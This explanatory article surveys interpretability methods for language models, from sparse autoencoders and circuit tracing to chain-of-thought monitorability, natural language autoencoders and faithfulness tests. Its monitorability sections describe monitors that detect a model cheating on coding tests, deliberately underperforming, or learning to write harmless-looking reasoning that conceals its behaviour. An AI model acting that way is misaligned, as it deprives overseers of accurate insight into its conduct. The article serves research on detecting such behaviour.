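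The autoencoder is a second, much simpler network. It turns an activation *h* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from those features:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of *W*_d form the dictionary, with one fixed pattern for each feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make this loss small over millions of activations:

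L = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the features. If λ is 0.1, a description with three active features that add up to 12 and an error of 2 has a loss of 3.2. Another with thirty active features that add up to 25 and an error of 1 has a loss of 3.5, so training favours the description with fewer features even though it is less accurate. The dictionary patterns also need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every feature and enlarging its pattern to match. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features.

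Training produces the features as numbers, without names. To label a feature, software collects the passages where the feature is most active, and often the output words it makes more likely. A language model then writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model can check the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

This works unevenly. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, has a dictionary of about 65,000 for one layer of the open model Qwen3-32B. The machine-written label for feature 37041 is "Shawn, Dawn, Darren, dopamine", which may reflect something about spelling but is nearly useless for explaining an output. The catalogue's display for this feature draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, or about two million tokens, so it could easily miss a rare but important use of the feature.

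More appealing labels can mislead as well. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature researchers took to mean "God" could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different features. The staffing firm could start with a label such as "ambition", but it would have to look at weak activations and near misses before telling anyone that ambition explained the word "driven".

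The reconstruction error also contains information the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When OpenAI's researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so the dictionary evidently missed much of what GPT-4 relies on. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in sentences instead of a list of features, but it also has to rebuild the activation from its description.

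### From features to a circuit

A circuit shows how one active feature leads to another, which a list of active features doesn't. In the best-known published example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have learned to put "Austin" after "Dallas" and "capital" without any middle step.

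To find out, the researchers trained replacements for the model's MLP blocks, called transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a small number of active features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

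A model with these replacements is only a rough copy. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tested such a copy of a smaller model, and its top prediction for the next token matched the original's about half the time. For a particular prompt, the software therefore adds the missing difference at every layer and token as an "error node". It also holds the attention patterns fixed to those of the original run. These corrections make the output match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

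Fixing the attention patterns makes the links between features easy to calculate. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is how active the source is and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The contributions add up to the target's input before its threshold. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature might have an input of 5, of which 3.5 comes from features for Dallas, 0.8 from features for "state" and 0.7 from error nodes. An analyst could then say where 86 percent of that input came from. The software works backwards from the answer in this way and removes weak links, and people group the features that seem to belong together. The finished diagram is an attribution graph.

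In the Dallas graph, features for the city feed a group that represents Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed another group that pushes the model towards naming some capital. The two groups meet in features that promote "Austin". Dallas also links directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut, and a description of only the two-step route would be incomplete.

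The graph also can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas", because the software copies the attention patterns. For some prompts, that is the interesting part. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those successes covered only part of the mechanism. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. At that rate, the staffing firm could study a handful of summaries but not thousands.

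### Changing activations to test an explanation

An attribution graph describes the replacement components, so researchers still have to show that the original model works the same way. They do this by changing something inside the original model and observing how its output changes.

Activation patching compares two runs. *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples* describes it as a way to locate the parts of a model that matter for a prediction, using a "clean" input and a "corrupt" one. For the capitals, the clean prompt could mention Dallas and the corrupt one Oakland. Let *D* be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento", and suppose *D* is 4 with Dallas and −4 with Oakland. The analyst reruns the Oakland prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Dallas run, and *D* rises to 2. The share of the difference that this activation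 restores is

(*D* patched − *D* corrupt) / (*D* clean − *D* corrupt) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75 percent

The activation evidently carries much of the information that distinguishes the two prompts at that point. Patching doesn't show whether this information is the city, the state or the finished answer. To find out, the analyst has to compare layers or choose other pairs, such as Dallas and Houston, which are in the same state.

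Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. It has the same two weaknesses as deleting words from a prompt. The rest of the model may almost never receive a zero from that component, and another component may do the same job.

Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction *v*, with a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) describes the most famous case, from 2024. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers. This shows that the feature can cause the model to mention the bridge, but not that it does so at ordinary strength, because a large enough push along any of many directions will change what a model writes. Ablating the feature on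 ordinary prompts about the bridge would be a better test of its usual effect.

Lindsey and colleagues combined these methods on the Dallas circuit. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they inserted features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". These swaps are good evidence for the middle step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name the capital of the inserted territory. They don't measure how much the direct link from Dallas to Austin contributes to the answer when nobody intervenes.

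The example no longer depends on transcoders alone. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the model's own neurons and found that the neurons were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. On the same kind of question about cities and capitals, they found small groups of neurons for the step from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Because neurons are parts of the original model, this approach needs no trained imitation and has no imitation error, but it helps only if people can tell what the neurons do.

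### The dispute over readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that a model's neurons can mostly be interpreted. He had helped establish the opposite view through a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now attributes much of the apparent disorder to weak tools and older network designs.

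Cammarata's best example comes from an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers cited it for years as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. In language models, he describes neurons that start with one pattern and extend to related ones during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

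Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 percent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing, and he advises against relying on any one score.

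Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. People can disagree about this evidence because the neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it contributes. Shone, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Dunlap, also of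 Anthropic, prefer to look at contributions. They report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but counting by contributions will nearly always make neurons appear to have fewer unrelated functions.

The choice of criterion also affects the comparison with 2023. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer one uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the original project. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The sampling error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. Better tools or a more generous definition could explain it, but the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

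The newspaper also reports Nanda's worry that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it, and that a harmless neuron could contribute to something harmful when it fires in combination with another. Better labels would not remove this worry, and the size of the models makes the problem harder. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if 2 to 4 percent of the poles are unexplained, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000 unexplained poles.

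*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied a different model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't directly check the 90 percent figure. On every run, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If the loss had started at 2, the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen by about 6 percent.

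Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding, since "mentions Colorado" could pass even if the neuron also responded to Utah. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

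Later that month, an outside check published under a pseudonym, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fits Goodfire's view. But they needed a larger number, and the number is what matters to a person who wants to explain one word of a summary. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

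The post also notes that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the block that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router sorting tokens before they reached the neurons. Despite the post's title, none of this shows that the neurons lack a main function. The labelling study that would bear on Cammarata's 90 percent figure is still to come.

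The evidence so far suggests that neurons are a better starting point than most researchers assumed in 2023. But it is most convincing for strong activations, which limits its use for a problem like the staffing firm's. A difference of a few percentage points in how often a model writes "driven" could come from many weak activations together rather than from one neuron activating strongly. Goodfire's ablations remove these weak activations, and its descriptions predict them least well.

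Neurons may not need to be perfectly interpretable to be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything new. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

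### Models that are readable by design

All of these methods start with a model that nobody designed to be understood. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that this is the wrong place to start. Her central argument is that an explanation that agreed with the original model in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a person who relies on it will be misled in one case out of ten, usually without knowing which.

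Rudin argues that readable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones when the data consists of meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses only age, sex and previous offences, yet it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use.

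Her reply works much less well for generative AI, because an application letter doesn't come in meaningful columns and no short list of rules can summarise one. A firm can still apply her argument when deciding which tasks to give a language model. The staffing firm, for example, could rank applicants with a readable formula based on qualifications and experience, and use the language model only to draft text that has no influence on the ranking.

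Guide Labs, a company in San Francisco, is trying to build readability into the language model itself. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has eight billion weights and passes its activations through a layer of concepts just before it chooses a token. By the company's account, about 33,000 of the concepts have names that came from labelled training data, and the model found roughly 100,000 more on its own. A residual carries whatever the concepts miss. The score of each possible token *i* is then a plain sum:

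*z*ᵢ = Σₖ *c*ₖ*m*ₖᵢ + *r*ᵢ

Here *c*ₖ is how active concept *k* is, *m*ₖᵢ is how strongly that concept favours the token, and *r*ᵢ is the residual's share. Guide Labs says the concepts supply more than 84 percent of the contribution to tokens on held-out text. Because the model uses this sum to compute its output, no second network is needed to imitate that computation, and a user can turn a concept down and immediately see which words become less likely.

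Although the sum is exact, the concept names may be inaccurate. A concept trained on examples of leadership could also pick up information about gender if the two were correlated in the labels. The formula also covers only the last step. It might show that "leadership" raised the score of "driven" for one applicant, but the layers that set how active "leadership" is remain as hard to interpret as in any other model. The firm would still have to swap applicants' names or patch activations to find out why men's applications activate the concept more.

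It is also unclear how much the design reduces performance. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and says, based on its own comparison, that the model performs nearly as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. The comparison covers only models of modest size, so it doesn't show whether a much larger model could pass everything through named concepts without losing ability.

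## Explanations written in words

Explanations written in words can be read without specialist training, whereas an attribution graph takes a specialist hours to interpret. A recruiter who wants to know why a model's summary describes a candidate as "driven" can ask the model. The firm's analysts may be able to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. If they have access to the weights, they can also have a second model describe the first model's activations in English. All three methods might produce the sentence "He captained his football team, which suggests drive", but the explanations come from different processes and can be false for different reasons.

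### Reasons that a model gives afterwards

When the recruiter asks for a reason, the software sends the model the whole conversation with the new question at the end, and the model generates a likely continuation. Attention lets it draw on what its layers computed for the earlier tokens, so some information about how it produced the summary can reach the answer. But the people who rate answers during training can't see that computation, so they can't reward accurate reasons over merely convincing ones. If the firm pasted in a summary by a human clerk and asked the model why it had chosen "driven", it would probably give an equally convincing reason.

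In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can make new inferences when it answers a follow-up question about its output. With the full text available, it may combine clues that it didn't combine when it wrote the output. The answer is also of little use if the model tends to deceive.

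There is also evidence that models can put only part of their internal activity into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models that Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation *h* changes the last layer's activations, for the same token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. The lens then turns an activation into a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

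lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*))

Here *norm* rescales the list, *W* is the matrix the model uses to score words, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. Each word therefore has its own direction in the activations. J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce. This part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

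To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space, the researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the pattern's variance. Swapping this part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder did so in 5 percent.

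What a model can report may also differ from what guides its writing. Anthropic's study summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space for a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a related test, the model continued a story in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the prompt asked when the events took place. A question can therefore bring out information that the model would otherwise use without being able to report.

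Choosing an adjective for a summary may be more like continuing a passage than naming the passage's language. If so, an applicant's gender could affect whether the model chooses the word "driven" without appearing in the reason the model gives, even if training never taught the model to hide anything. This is an inference from the language experiments, and nobody tested it on job applications.

Despite the 10 percent figure, the J-space is important for multi-step reasoning. When the researchers removed its most active contents, performance on such reasoning fell to near zero, although the model still wrote fluently. Anthropic calls the lens an imperfect method, partly because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who was sceptical about readable neurons, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

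### The chain of thought

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain can help produce the answer. The calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can do in a row. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit because the result becomes input for later tokens and passes through all the layers again. To multiply 27 by 43, for example, a model might write that 27 × 40 is 1,080 and 27 × 3 is 81, and then only has to add them.

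A model needs to write out reasoning steps to solve a hard enough problem. On an easy problem, its chain of thought may instead justify an answer that it would have given anyway.

Even a chain of thought that the model needs to reach its answer leaves a lot out. The multiplication above doesn't show how the model got 1,080 or why it split 43 into 40 and 3. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that larger models do more computation for each token, which gives them more opportunity to reason without writing the steps down.

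A cause can also affect the chain without appearing in it. Suppose a man's name makes the model more likely to mention his football captaincy in its chain and less likely to mention a weak reference. The captaincy then leads the model to describe him as "driven". The captaincy did contribute to the output, but the chain leaves out the name that led the model to mention it. Experiments with planted hints have found omissions of this kind.

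Training affects how much a chain of thought reveals. OpenAI says it treats the chain as a private workspace during reinforcement learning and doesn't penalise the model for what it writes there. If a developer rewarded chains for looking harmless, the model could learn to write harmless-looking chains without changing its behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI tries to avoid strong direct training pressure on chains of thought for this reason.

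Customers often can't read a model's full chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, that Anthropic has a mode that returns the raw chain, and that Google displays full reasoning in its web console but not through its API. A summary can leave out an important sentence, and a deployer who receives only the summary can't check it against the original.

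### Measuring legibility and coverage

Nobody can directly measure whether a chain of thought matches the model's internal reasoning, because that would require a full account of that reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and two colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed two properties that a reader can judge from the text, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025).

Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning in the chain of thought. Coverage measures whether the chain contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Both are scored from 0 to 4. A chain in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, since the user may not be able to read it, but can still get 4 for coverage.

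In one example, the problem is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A chain consisting only of "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. In another chain, the model correctly derives 5, then rejects it because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and arrives at 2.92. If the model nevertheless answers 5, this chain gets 4 on both scales, because it contains all the necessary reasoning in readable form and the scores don't measure whether the chain agrees with the answer.

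A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the chains using a long written prompt. Emmons and colleagues first tested it on one chemistry problem. They damaged a good chain by hand, either making the language increasingly flowery or nonsensical or deleting more and more of the derivation. They adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched their own, so this test mainly shows that they had calibrated the rater on those examples.

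The second check used chains from hard questions that a model had answered correctly. Software encoded the text, rewrote it in an invented language, removed an important step or deleted everything. The original chains scored close to 100 percent of the maximum, while those with damaged language scored between 0 and 50 percent for legibility. Deleting steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high, which suggests the rater can distinguish between legibility and coverage. The researchers warn that real chains may become unreadable or incomplete in ways they didn't simulate.

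They then rated five models on difficult tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. They included only correct answers, because a confused chain of thought behind a wrong answer might reflect low ability rather than hidden reasoning.

| Model | Legibility, % of maximum | Coverage, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
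| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Where coverage lapsed, Qwen3's reasoning sometimes seemed to contain a disguised guess at a crucial step, or cited a result as remembered from a textbook. Some of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought left out most of the required calculations.

Emmons and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the rater favoured its own output. Most scores barely changed, though Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6 percent. Both raters are Gemini models, so this doesn't rule out a preference for chains in the Gemini style. A more capable rater may also count a larger jump in reasoning as trivial and give a full coverage score to a chain that a person couldn't follow.

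These results are encouraging for hard problems, but they provide little evidence about a task like the staffing firm's. A two-line summary is easy enough to write without a chain of thought, and there is no single correct answer to select for. A chain that lists the captaincy, infers ambition and ends with "driven" could be legible and complete even if the model would have used the word anyway because of the applicant's name. Emmons and colleagues distinguish their measures from faithfulness and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a reader.

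### Monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as "the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's ...". The monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and might predict whether the model cheated on a coding test, relied on a hint or treated people differently by gender. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the chain, because a more capable monitor can infer more from the same chain.

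Guan and colleagues explain that monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing from the chain of thought, or because the monitor can't understand it. However, monitoring doesn't require every step to be written out. If a model leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, anyone who knows that product can still follow the calculation.

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which fall into three types:

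- Intervention tests change something in the prompt or environment, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain that this change altered the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions. Experts list these in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a property of the output that software can check, such as whether a program cheats, and ask the monitor to predict it.

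The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes as the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. Suppose a hint changed the answer in 100 cases and the monitor detects 80 of them. In another 100 cases the hint had no effect, and the monitor correctly clears 90. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because its specificity is 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores about 0.25.

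OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models of 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the models' chains of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so some differences could be due to chance. One test of whether models' reasoning reveals flattery gave very low scores. The generally good result may not last. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI has reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

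In the same evaluations, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and the models wrote a new chain of thought before each reply. Monitors improved more when they could read the new chains than when they saw only the replies. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that a firm questioning a model about its output should, if possible, read the reasoning behind the reply.

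The monitorability score has needed correction. In an intervention test, the model answers each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the change has no real effect, chance will still produce an apparent effect in the right direction about half the time. The original method kept all the problems where this happened, although the monitor had no real effect to detect. In one test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to fall late in training, but Guan and colleagues traced the drop to these chance effects.

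Their new method uses 60 percent of the answers to select problems with a clear effect and the other 40 percent to calculate the score. In the later part of that training run, too few problems remained to report a score.

A monitor, like a surrogate model, can predict well for the wrong reasons, so a high score doesn't show that it has found the mechanism.

### Having another model describe the activations

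A natural language autoencoder tries to translate an activation directly into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* from a middle-to-late layer in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and computes a new activation, *ĥ*. Training tries to make the average error small:

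L = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The idea is that a description must contain most of the information in an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. If an activation is the two numbers 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstruction is 0.5 and 0.7, the error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

The two copies are trained differently. The reconstructor's output can be compared with the original activation, so training can adjust its weights directly to reduce the error. There is no correct description for the verbaliser to copy, so it is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to low errors more likely.

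At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read excerpts of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the point where each one ended. Both copies practised on these texts before the main training. They report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

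FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The practice stage reached about 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished autoencoders 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions suggested that it was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in a description, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had probably captured something the model used. The descriptions also referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

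### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The error formula does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished autoencoders for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

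A false statement can still help the reconstructor if it is close to the truth. For example, if a text is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names the wrong king still indicates roughly the right subject. Other false statements may have no effect on the reconstruction. The researchers deleted individual claims and found that removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones, but the differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

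Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it can make inferences that the original model never made, as a probe can. It could also repeat parts of the prompt, which would help the reconstructor without explaining how the original model processed them. The researchers saw some of this copying, though it didn't dominate. Opus's guesses in the practice stage may also have introduced biases, which nobody has studied carefully.

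Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. All these checks compare claims about the input text with the text itself. The same comparison cannot test the most interesting claims, which are about what the model is planning or suspects. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming important findings with other methods, as the company has done in audits before releasing models.

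Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that the method can't show which part of an activation led to a statement, how information combines across layers or what procedure the model follows. They add that some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

The method also requires a lot of computation. The main training stage for an open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens.

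The staffing firm could study a few summaries this way if it ran one of the open models for which Anthropic has released trained autoencoders. If the descriptions just before "driven" repeatedly mentioned a male applicant, the firm would have good reason to test names or erase the gender direction from the activations, but not enough evidence to conclude that gender had caused the wording.

### Activation oracles

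An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation instead of writing a general description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this using examples with known answers, classification tasks and predicting the surrounding text. In one demonstration, they trained a model to make the user guess a secret word, "tree", without writing it. The oracle identified the game and the word from the model's activations.

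Asking an oracle a direct question is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple method, rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by up to 10 percent, and the oracles produced confident but made-up explanations. An autoencoder's verbaliser is not given a question that could suggest an answer, so an unprompted mention of gender is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question about gender.

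*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that text alone. If the firm asked whether its model had registered that an applicant was a woman, the oracle could recover the name of her college and infer from it that she was. It would then answer yes, even though the model might not have registered this.

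## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A false explanation can be as convincing as a true one, so researchers distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. For example, an activation oracle asked whether a model registered an applicant's gender may answer "yes" because the model did, or because the oracle guessed the gender from the name of her college.

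Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staffing firm's model calls James "driven" and gives his football captaincy as the reason, which the recruiters find plausible. The analysts then generate 500 summaries for each of three versions of his application. "Driven" appears in 60 percent of the summaries of the original, 58 percent when James is an ordinary member of the team, and 35 percent when the captaincy stays but James is changed to Emily. The explanation is mostly false for this application, because changing the name had a much larger effect than removing the captaincy.

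An explanation can also be faithful to the model but hard to believe. If a stray line break above the hobbies section raised the rate, few recruiters would believe that it was the cause. People asked to score explanations would therefore favour the wrong one.

Nobody can check faithfulness directly, as Emmons and colleagues noted, so each test below checks for something that should happen if the explanation is true, and a failure is usually more informative than a pass.

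### Deletion tests

If a heat map highlights the words that mattered, deleting those words should change the answer, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores in their *ERASER* benchmark (2020):

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | highlighted words only)

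Say the firm asks its model whether an applicant has led a team, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. The probability falls to 0.25 without the highlighted words, and to 0.70 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score but, despite the name, a low sufficiency score, because a small drop with only the highlighted words means they were nearly enough on their own.

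Highlighting the whole application would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so a fair comparison requires every method to highlight the same number of words. A method that finds important words by deleting them also has an unfair advantage on a test that deletes words.

The main objection, as with occlusion, is that the altered text is unnatural. "Captain football led six" is not an application, and the 0.70 may reflect how the model handles fragments, as may the 0.25. A simple check is to delete the same number of randomly chosen words. If that lowers the probability to 0.45, damage to the text alone accounts for a drop of about 0.35, and the highlighted words add only another 0.20. Replacing the words with natural alternatives is better, though the result then depends on which alternatives are chosen.

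The same two scores, and the same objection to them, apply to components inside the model. Researchers can switch off a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, or switch off everything else and see whether it remains.

### Scrambling the model

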